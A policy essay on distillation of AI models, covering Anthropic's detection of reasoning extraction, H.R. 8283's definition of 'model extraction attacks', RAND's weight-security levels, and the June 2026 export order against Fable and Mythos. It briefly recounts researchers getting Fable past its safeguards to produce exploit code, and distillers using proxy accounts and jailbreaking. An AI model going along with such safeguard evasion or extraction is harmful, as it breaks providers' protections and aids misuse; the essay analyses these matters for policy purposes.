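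For models such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic first applied this check only to accounts created on or after 31 August, where it saw the most abuse. This spared existing customers but left their accounts unchecked. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, apply it to all accounts. On several models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a banned distiller can't easily move its collected conversations to a new account.

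Many legitimate programs also edit earlier messages. They shorten a long conversation to save money, insert reminders, or add tools halfway through. Their developers now have to rewrite that code or use Anthropic's replacements, some of which are still in testing. Removing the reasoning blocks keeps a program running but can make Claude write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic also tells developers who delete secrets or personal data from a conversation to delete all the reasoning that came after it, so a hospital that removes a patient's name from an early message also loses Claude's later reasoning.

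Anthropic added a detector for attempts to extract reasoning, and it sets tighter limits for accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, including those it classes as reasoning extraction or frontier model development. It limits these charges to categories where it measures few false positives. The charges make repeated probing more expensive, but a legitimate customer whose request is wrongly blocked may also pay without getting a response.

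The company bore some of the cost itself. 许 reports that it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output). Giving up that revenue partly answers Stout's worry that providers will neglect their own security if the government protects them, though Anthropic admits that doing nothing is often easier for a provider, because distillers pay.

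Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". This figure excludes ordinary answers, which any customer can still collect, and Anthropic can only measure the extraction it detects. What distillers still get could also be useful to them. Even a 99% cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have left 1.5 million, almost twice the number of R1 samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models.

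The figures for bans are also hard to reconcile. The October announcement reports tens of thousands of banned accounts linked to distillation, some of them closed within two hours of starting an attack. In July, Chhabra had mentioned millions of banned accounts a week. That larger number may include accounts that resellers had opened but not yet used. Still, the large fall in captured reasoning is a success, and Anthropic achieved it without a new statute or restrictions on open weights.

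### Sharing warnings with competitors

Anthropic expects distillers to move to whichever provider defends itself least, so it urged other companies to adopt similar measures. It had already begun sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies in February.

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about acting together against suspected distillers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and competitors who agree on whom to serve can be accused of an illegal boycott. If they shared a list of suspected distillers and all refused to deal with anyone on it, they might cut off a start-up building a cheaper rival to all three, as well as Moonshot's resellers.

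CNAS points to a precedent in computer security. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information was technical and didn't reveal things like prices. Congress added an antitrust exemption in 2015. Distillation fits this framework badly because it involves misuse of an ordinary commercial service rather than malware or a break-in, so the guidance CNAS wants would have to cover it separately.

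The Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is legally unsettled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. The fingerprints that CNAS wants companies to exchange would be hashes, short codes calculated from each prompt, so that companies don't disclose customers' text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the distiller changes one word, so the companies would need codes that stay similar when the prompts are similar. These codes reveal more about what customers wrote than ordinary hashes do.

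CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users from the exchange. It also wants services that pass requests to many companies' models, such as OpenRouter, to take part, because they know which customer sent each request. OpenRouter already lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This won't stop a dishonest customer, but it helps an honest one, such as the university group, find a teacher model it may use.

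Sharing can also spread mistakes. In the earlier example, 91% of the first detector's flags were false, and if every provider automatically refused the flagged accounts, 9,990 innocent customers would lose access to all the leading closed models. It is safer for each provider to treat a competitor's warning as a reason to check its own records, and independent decisions would also look less like a boycott.

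## How US policy and bills define extraction

No existing US statute fits distillation well, so officials and legislators have had to decide which kinds they object to. In April 2026, the White House and a House committee took positions within two days of each other. The White House condemned covert, industrial-scale campaigns. The committee's bill would also cover a foreign customer who uses one honest account but breaks the provider's terms.

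### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios alleged that foreign entities, mainly in China, were extracting abilities from leading American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards). He said the copies don't fully match the originals but do about as well on some benchmarks at lower cost. He added that distillers can also remove security measures and the mechanisms meant to keep answers truthful and ideologically neutral.

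Kratsios did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The memorandum commits the government to sharing what it knows about the campaigns with American AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The government will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties, whereas IAPS wanted specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In June, according to Government Executive (2026), a presidential memo directed the defence secretary, the NSA's director and others to work with companies on security protocols against the theft and copying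 of advanced models.

Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation, which Sokhansanj quotes him as calling a "vital part" of creating open models. He repeated the point in July while accusing Moonshot. Axios thought that distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights. But The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* quotes a line from the memorandum that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from malicious exploitation. The line is a criticism of the published model as well as of how its developer obtained training data. Anyone can still download and alter such a model, and a business that does so may have had no part in the exploitation.

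### Where the bill stands

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In June, Huizenga proposed adding its full text to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), contains the latest public version. The same month, a coalition that included the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) also called on Congress to add H.R. 8283 to the defence bill.

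The House passed its defence bill in July (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a version that only a Senate committee had passed. A letter publicised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, lists three bills that senators had reportedly added to the Senate version. H.R. 8283 isn't among them, but the letter was about chip controls and might not have mentioned H.R. 8283 even if senators had added it. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283. By 6 December there was no sign that it had become law, either alone or within the defence bill.

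The June text differs from the version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), mainly in who would run the scheme. The Commerce Department, rather than the State Department, would identify attackers, publish their names and designate further countries of concern. The president would no longer have to act through the secretary of state to impose sanctions. The definition of an attack is unchanged.

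### What counts as an attack

The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so distilling an open-weight model or a French company's closed model would not count as an attack. A company counts as an owner if its contractual or intellectual property rights let it control access to the model. A provider could therefore benefit from the bill even if copyright and trade secret law turned out not to protect its model's answers.

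A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three tests:

- It gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another AI model.

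The third test doesn't require deception, and none of the tests sets a minimum number of queries. The third also depends on what each provider chooses to forbid, so a provider could change the reach of a federal sanctions law by editing its terms of service. Anthropic's terms prohibit training competing models, but a foreign online shop could still use Claude's answers to train its email sorter. If another provider's terms prohibited all training on its outputs, the same shop would meet the test by training its sorter on them.

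Despite the bill's title, its definition probably leaves out the clearest form of model theft, which is breaking into a server and copying the weight file. All three tests concern "querying", and this kind of theft doesn't seem to meet any of them. Yet the bill's opening statement lists weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire, and WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* describes the bill in the same way. Querying has so far revealed very little of a model's weights or architecture.

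A single request rarely shows what a customer will do with the answer, so the bill would let officials infer the purpose from the circumstances. These include the volume, pattern and timing of queries, a focus on particular capabilities, the use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same clues to identify MiniMax.

The same clues would fit a university in Toronto comparing its own new model with Claude. Its students might send thousands of maths problems from several accounts in the weeks before publication. The university would still have to meet one of the three tests, but the bill sets no standard of proof for inferring purpose. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, warned against accidentally criminalising ordinary academic benchmarking. H.R. 8283 doesn't make extraction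 itself a crime, but a public accusation could seriously harm a university.

H.R. 8283 excludes training that complies with the provider's terms or that the provider has expressly authorised. FDD Action says in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that this separates legitimate research from theft. The exclusion protects customers who use a provider's official distillation tools, but it also lets the provider decide which research is legitimate. A researcher whose project might compete with the provider would have to ask that provider for permission.

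### Whom the bill could punish

The bill imposes consequences for an attack only if an "entity of concern" carries it out. The term covers people and companies in China or Russia, along with their subsidiaries and anyone they control. Commerce could add other countries under US arms embargoes. The term also covers any foreign person, from any country, who conducts or attempts an extraction attack.

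Commerce would have 180 days to determine who had carried out attacks, and another 30 to report to Congress. It would have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it had identified as conducting or directing attacks in the past year. The bill provides no procedure for a company to see the evidence against it or to ask Commerce to remove its name.

A committee of several agencies would then vote on whether to add attackers, and any affiliates they own at least half of, to the Entity List. On a literal reading, this vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment was complete, so the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 would not require a vote. Commerce can already list the companies behind those campaigns without a new law. If Commerce took the full 180 days for its assessment, it would have only a month to find new attacks before the vote was due.

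The president could also block the property of the entities Commerce identified and forbid Americans to deal with them, including in response to earlier attacks. The bill says the president "may" impose these sanctions. Just Security considers this a strength, because a laboratory has a reason to stop if the president can then withhold the sanctions. But a president could also name the laboratories and never sanction them.

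The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would affect very few additional people and entities, and would cost $35 million up to 2031 if Congress provides the money. This forecast of how the government would use the law doesn't narrow what the law would allow.

The bill may be too narrow in how it treats foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts. It defines them separately, but directs Commerce to look for them only among entities of concern. An independent reseller in Singapore that sold accounts to Chinese laboratories but never extracted anything itself might not qualify, although a Singapore start-up that broke a provider's terms with its own account would.

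### Four cases

A Chinese laboratory that opened thousands of accounts under false names and trained a model on Claude's answers would meet the test on credentials. It would almost certainly meet the test on access controls too, since Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. Its location would also make it an entity of concern. Commerce would have to put it on the public list, and the laboratory could face both an Entity List vote and blocking sanctions.

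Suppose a start-up in Canada pays for one account in its own name and trains a competing coding assistant on the model's answers. It has deceived nobody, but it has broken terms that forbid this use, so it meets the third test. It is also an entity of concern, because the definition includes any foreign person who carries out an attack. The start-up would face the same possible penalties as the Chinese laboratory. Officials might never look for it, or might decide that sanctions would be absurd. But if Commerce identified the start-up as an attacker in its assessment, the bill would require Commerce to list it.

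A university in Ohio that did the same thing would also have carried out a "model extraction attack", because that definition doesn't mention nationality. The bill would not let the government list or sanction the university, because it is American, but foreign partners who took part in the querying would not be protected. The bill also doesn't define "United States person". US sanctions rules usually count anyone in the country as a US person, but a narrower definition could exclude a visiting doctoral student.

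Finally, an American software company might download a listed laboratory's published weights and adapt them for its customers. It wouldn't have attacked a closed model, because it hasn't queried one, and the public list alone wouldn't stop it from using the weights. But blocking sanctions on the laboratory could affect payments, hosting or licences, and Just Security says they would raise "hard questions" for American firms in this position.

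### Why the sponsors want a broad law

Huizenga told WIRX that distillation is a "new frontier of Chinese economic coercion" and intellectual property theft. FDD Action argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get around the chip controls, and that sanctions would outweigh what they gain from an attack. Hansen wants to give the United States more time to develop its models safely. These arguments are all about China, so they don't explain why the law should treat the Canadian start-up as an attacker.

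The better reasons for a broad definition are practical. A laboratory that buys answers through a chain of resellers can claim that it never opened a false account, and its intent may be hard to prove, but a breach of the terms is much easier to show. A law limited to Chinese and Russian entities would also give laboratories a reason to query through a company elsewhere whose true owners officials couldn't identify. If the law covers all foreigners, officials don't have to prove who controls that company before they act.

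The broad definition has these advantages, but it would be easier to accept if officials could ignore harmless breaches. They can choose whether to impose sanctions, but they must list any attacker they identify. Such a broad definition could also make it harder to get help from allies. The bill calls for a diplomatic strategy to enlist them against extraction, yet it could put their start-ups on a public list of attackers for breaking an American company's terms.

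### The Center for Data Innovation's four criticisms

Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to make four changes to the bill and then pass it. She mainly objects that the definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and can forbid things that pose little or no security risk. She would base the offence on intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

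Her second criticism is that officials would probably rely on what AI companies told them, without independent checks, and might put the wrong organisation on the public list. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, with classified sources left out. Just Security views the list more favourably, arguing that it and the reports to Congress would make public some of the work that agencies normally do in secret. That would be an improvement over Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot, which came without any public evidence. But the bill forbids Commerce to disclose a provider's confidential information in the list without the provider's permission, so unless officials also publish the summary Maldonado proposes, readers might learn little more than who was accused.

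Maldonado also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. The bill already covers only attacks on closed models, but she expects political pressure to extend it beyond its original targets. Security testing would need protection even under a narrower definition, since testers may open false accounts to see whether a provider detects them. The academic exemption would need careful wording, because a company could run an extraction campaign through a university partner.

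Finally, she asks the government to explain how its own AI work fits the standard it would apply to others. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, but research she cites found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military query. She thinks this pressures the department to train around the refusals. She accepts that distilling a model the government has lawfully bought or licensed is very different from fraud. The bill wouldn't apply to American agencies, so her criticism is more about persuading other countries than about legal risk.

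### A narrower definition

Deleting the third test would not be enough to carry out Maldonado's main proposal. The first test also mentions "contractual" access controls, and a provider could argue that its ban on training is one of them. A definition closer to what she suggests might read:

> A model extraction attack is a systematic effort to obtain a closed model's capabilities by querying it, in order to train another model. It counts as an attack only if the person intentionally gains access through false identities or credentials they have no right to use. Breaking the owner's terms of service does not by itself make it an attack.

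The bill already requires suppliers of fraudulent accounts to act "knowingly and intentionally", so adding "intentionally" would hold the people who use those accounts to a similar standard. Officials could still use the existing list of circumstances to show that an effort was systematic. A fixed query threshold would be clearer, but distillers could stay just below it or split their requests among several companies.

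| Case | H.R. 8283 (June text) | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory with thousands of false accounts | Attack, with possible sanctions | Attack, with possible sanctions |
| Canadian start-up breaking terms with its own account | Attack, with possible sanctions | No attack |
| US university breaking terms with its own account | Attack, but no penalty | No attack |
| US firm adapting a listed laboratory's weights | No attack, but sanctions on the laboratory could affect it | No attack, but sanctions on the laboratory could affect it |

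The narrower version would miss a Chinese company whose foreign subsidiary extracted a model openly, under its real name. This is less of a problem, because the provider knows whose account it is and can close it. If the company came back under a false name and continued extracting, it would meet the definition. The narrower version might also miss a customer who gave a real name but disguised its location. Congress could cover that case by adding deliberate evasion of access controls, which Maldonado elsewhere includes in the conduct she wants regulated.

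### Leaving the definition to NIST

On 22 October, Representatives Pat Harrigan (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) announced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson, NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from much of the sharing between open models that has helped the field advance.

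Johnson and Hansen both draw that line in the wrong place. Johnson describes a distillation attack as training one model on another's outputs and reasoning, which would include the online shop and its email sorter. Hansen makes the opposite mistake and describes distillation itself as something companies do with false accounts.

Harrigan's argument for acting is economic. He fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much, wait for the American market to falter, and then use the money it has saved to overtake them. He gives no source for the percentages. His bill is much milder than H.R. 8283. It relies on voluntary guidance and would not automatically treat the Canadian start-up as an entity of concern, but NIST's director could designate particular people or organisations, including the start-up.

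A NIST definition would be easier to revise than a statute as techniques change. It could still affect Americans, because a provider that followed the guidance would apply it to all its traffic. If NIST listed large numbers of similar maths questions as a warning sign, the university in Ohio could lose its account just as a Chinese laboratory could.

H.R. 8283 would let AI providers report attacks to Commerce in confidence, but Just Security points out that it doesn't address sharing among the companies themselves. A Senate proposal, described in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), would give providers a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate in good faith and only to address a covered security risk. These risks include distillation of American models by adversaries. The more kinds of distillation the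 definition covered, the more customers the largest providers could lawfully act against together.

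## Security duties and export controls on unreleased weights

H.R. 8283 probably doesn't cover copying the weight file, which is the most direct way to steal a model. Yet almost everyone agrees that a company may keep its weights secret and defend them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares leading developers' safety policies and found in each one a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated thieves. Guarding secret weights hardly burdens open-weight developers. People disagree more about whether governments should use export law to decide which foreigners may have a model, or even use it.

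### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, security companies and AI developers. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each class. It also listed 38 ways to gain access to a weight file, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons.

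| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading hacking organisations, mostly state agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the model is a top priority for them |

A system at each level must also stop all the weaker attackers. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a company can reach SL3 without defending against them. Even SL5 is not a guarantee, since RAND defines it as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

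Large weight files are slow to copy over a restricted connection. If a company limits all traffic leaving the machines that hold a two-terabyte file to ten megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy the file over the network, which gives the company time to notice. Most staff and software need only the model's answers, so the company can also give them an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Neither measure stops distillation, which RAND includes among its 38 methods. The experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible distillation and the other AI-specific attacks were.

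*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 assessment, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' judgements, since companies reveal little about their defences. If these judgements are right, a foreign intelligence agency determined to get a leading model's weights could probably do so.

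*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 as signs of poor basic security. In March, a badly configured website system revealed the company's Mythos Preview model early, and Anthropic later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, which is much less than having its weights.

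The same assessment recommends that companies start with the models they use only internally, and defend the riskiest against the class of attacker SL4 is meant to stop. These can include models more capable than any on sale, and versions without safeguards that researchers keep for testing. Anthropic has already taken some steps towards SL4. It allows only approved programs to run on certain machines. It also limits outgoing traffic, but does so through the network, whereas SL4 requires the limits to be in the hardware.

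### Security duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Meta would therefore have to protect an open-weight model's weights until it published them, but not afterwards.

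New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 required developers to protect models within their control, which would exclude copies that other people had downloaded. New York has since amended the Act to follow California's law more closely.

The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the European Commission could enforce this from August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more detailed, and requires developers that sign it to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights can already be downloaded.

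This last exemption makes sense as a safety rule, because a thief gains no new dangerous ability from a model that is worse than a free one. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a closed model could become exempt soon after its release. Its developer would still have a commercial reason to guard the weights.

California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by describing SL2 defences and maintaining them. In a later report on compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified four things a security regime needs: capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 provides for fines but doesn't require an outside audit of a developer's security. The law puts little burden on open-weight developers, but its requirements may be too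 weak for developers of closed models.

### How export controls work

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US system, the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a licence depends roughly on four questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item at all? They cover goods, software and "technology", which means technical information, but generally not information that somebody has published.
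2. Is the item on the control list? Each entry has a code and a set of countries to which it applies.
3. Is anyone exporting it? Sending it abroad counts. So does releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export" to that person's country.
4. Who will receive it, and for what purpose? A company may need a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans certain military uses.

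BIS can also notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the export control list. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the new entry, 4E091, covered closed models above a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, but not models with published weights. The rule also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, much as the EU code does. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time.

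The rule had little time to affect anyone before BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes 4E091 as "currently not enforced", which suggests that the entry may have remained in the regulations after the announcement.

### Why published weights escape

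Software counts as published, and generally falls outside the regulations, once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. This is because requiring a licence to send a file to Beijing achieves nothing if anyone there can already download it.

The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the exemption also reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that stopped him from publishing encryption code. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the code was protected speech, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Nobody knows whether courts would treat weights the same way. Unlike source code, which programmers write and read, a weight file is trillions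 of numbers that no person wrote. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections however courts would rule.

The diffusion rule exempted published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one data centre abroad, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

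The exemption for published weights mattered less for a company like Anthropic, which would destroy most of its business by publishing its best model to avoid export paperwork, than for a developer that already had reasons to publish, such as a chipmaker that gives models away. Just Security points out that extending the controls to published weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Some weights would still get past the controls, which would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

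### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to models whose weights had not left Anthropic's control. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie reports that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

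Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

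The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, describing it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks says the government had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor. Every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

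Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check. If the result is right, the order didn't deny a foreign attacker much. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and a US order could not disable copies of them.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, it let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, it dropped it for both Mythos and Fable, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

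By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

### Is using a model an export?

The order assumed that Anthropic exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable to check a contract receives text, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Commerce had not usually applied export rules to this kind of access, which is why CNAS wanted to cut off Chinese laboratories through a sanctions order instead.

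Harvard Law Review argues that the order had a weak legal basis. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that the possibility of access isn't one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code.

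Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into release, because a rival can copy a model's abilities with enough of its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and a machine converts into object code, the form a computer runs. An engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release.

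Another weakness of the reply is that a distiller never receives the weights. Cutting off every foreigner because a few might distil the model is also very broad. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but its order also covered civilians in countries such as Denmark.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He thinks the weights are the best fit for export law, but since they stay on Anthropic's servers, a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. A second theory is that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if Fable told someone how to build a controlled cyberattack tool. Just Security makes a similar argument about information on weapons, and notes that the problem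 would remain whatever governments did about weights. But Commerce's letter named the two models and did not single out dangerous answers, and it's hard to see how this theory could justify blocking help with contracts.

Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had less reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered such access.

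Anthropic's possible defences also had problems. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have used the exemption for published software because people everywhere could use Fable, but Anthropic had published a service and kept the software secret. A stronger argument may apply to sanctions law, under which Congress has barred the president from restricting "informational materials". A company that sued over the order on 23 June argued that Fable and its answers are such materials. If a court agreed, the sanctions order that CNAS proposed could face the same objection.

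Commerce withdrew its order a week after that lawsuit began, so the court had much less reason to settle the question. Commerce withdrew the order without conceding that it was unlawful, and could issue a similar order again.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the view that officials should stop a possible export first and judge the technical evidence later. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is strongest for published weights, which the export rules mostly do not restrict. It is weaker for a hosted model because the provider can switch the model off at any time, though the provider can't recall an attack plan the model has already written.

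Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. A secret letter on a Friday evening was a poor substitute for that process, even if the officials who sent it were sincerely worried.

### What can still be controlled after release

The order could work only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. Khawam argues that export controls on published weights need the right chokepoints. The most effective time to apply controls is before release, while one company still holds the file, but the exemption for published information lets an American company publish the weights unless the government changes the rules.

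After release, controls can only target what people need to run the model, which for one as large as Kimi K3 means advanced chips or rented servers. Export controls already cover many of those chips. Rented servers are harder to control because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service. The Remote Access Security Act could change this where the underlying technology is controlled. Commerce also once proposed requiring American cloud companies to report certain foreign customers who train large models, but never put the rule into effect.

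A restriction on servers would miss small models and data centres in China, as would MacCarthy's proposed ban. Just Security concluded in August that export controls still impose real costs on makers of advanced chips, but are unlikely to work against technology that spreads through open-weight releases and the people who adapt them.

### What customers learned

If the hospital from earlier had used Fable to summarise letters, it would have lost the model on a Friday evening with no notice, even if every doctor there was American. It could have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 that night, but it would have had to check whether its summaries were good enough. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems, the group Mythos was meant to help.

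The law firm Greenberg Traurig told businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need internal checks on the nationality of people who use AI. If a future order allowed Americans to keep using a model, a business might have to prove which of its staff qualified. The same would apply to a software company that had built the model into a product for its customers.

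Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order. That may be true of the marketing, but GLM-5.2 was probably going to be released anyway, since a model like it can't be trained and tested overnight.

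They also think the order did lasting damage to foreign trust in American AI. This is plausible, but Chinese models had been gaining users for well over a year, so it will be hard to tell how much of any further shift the order caused.

Downloaded weights would have protected the hospital from this kind of shutdown, though in June it would have had to accept a somewhat less capable model. Downloaded weights also stay the same until their user changes them. Fable returned in July with the new filter, which Anthropic admits blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so a customer who had tested it in June had to test it again. A business that prefers a closed model can still keep an open one tested and ready in case its provider receives another letter.

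## Limits on using Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, US officials were discussing how to stop American companies from using a Chinese model, a month after the government had stopped foreigners from using two American models. Such a restriction would apply to the finished model and the people who run it, few of whom have ever tried to copy a closed model.

### Kimi K3 and its licence

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own service, and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, much larger than DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

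*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings placed K3 third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first for front-end coding. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", and British and American government testers found it well behind the best of them at hacking.

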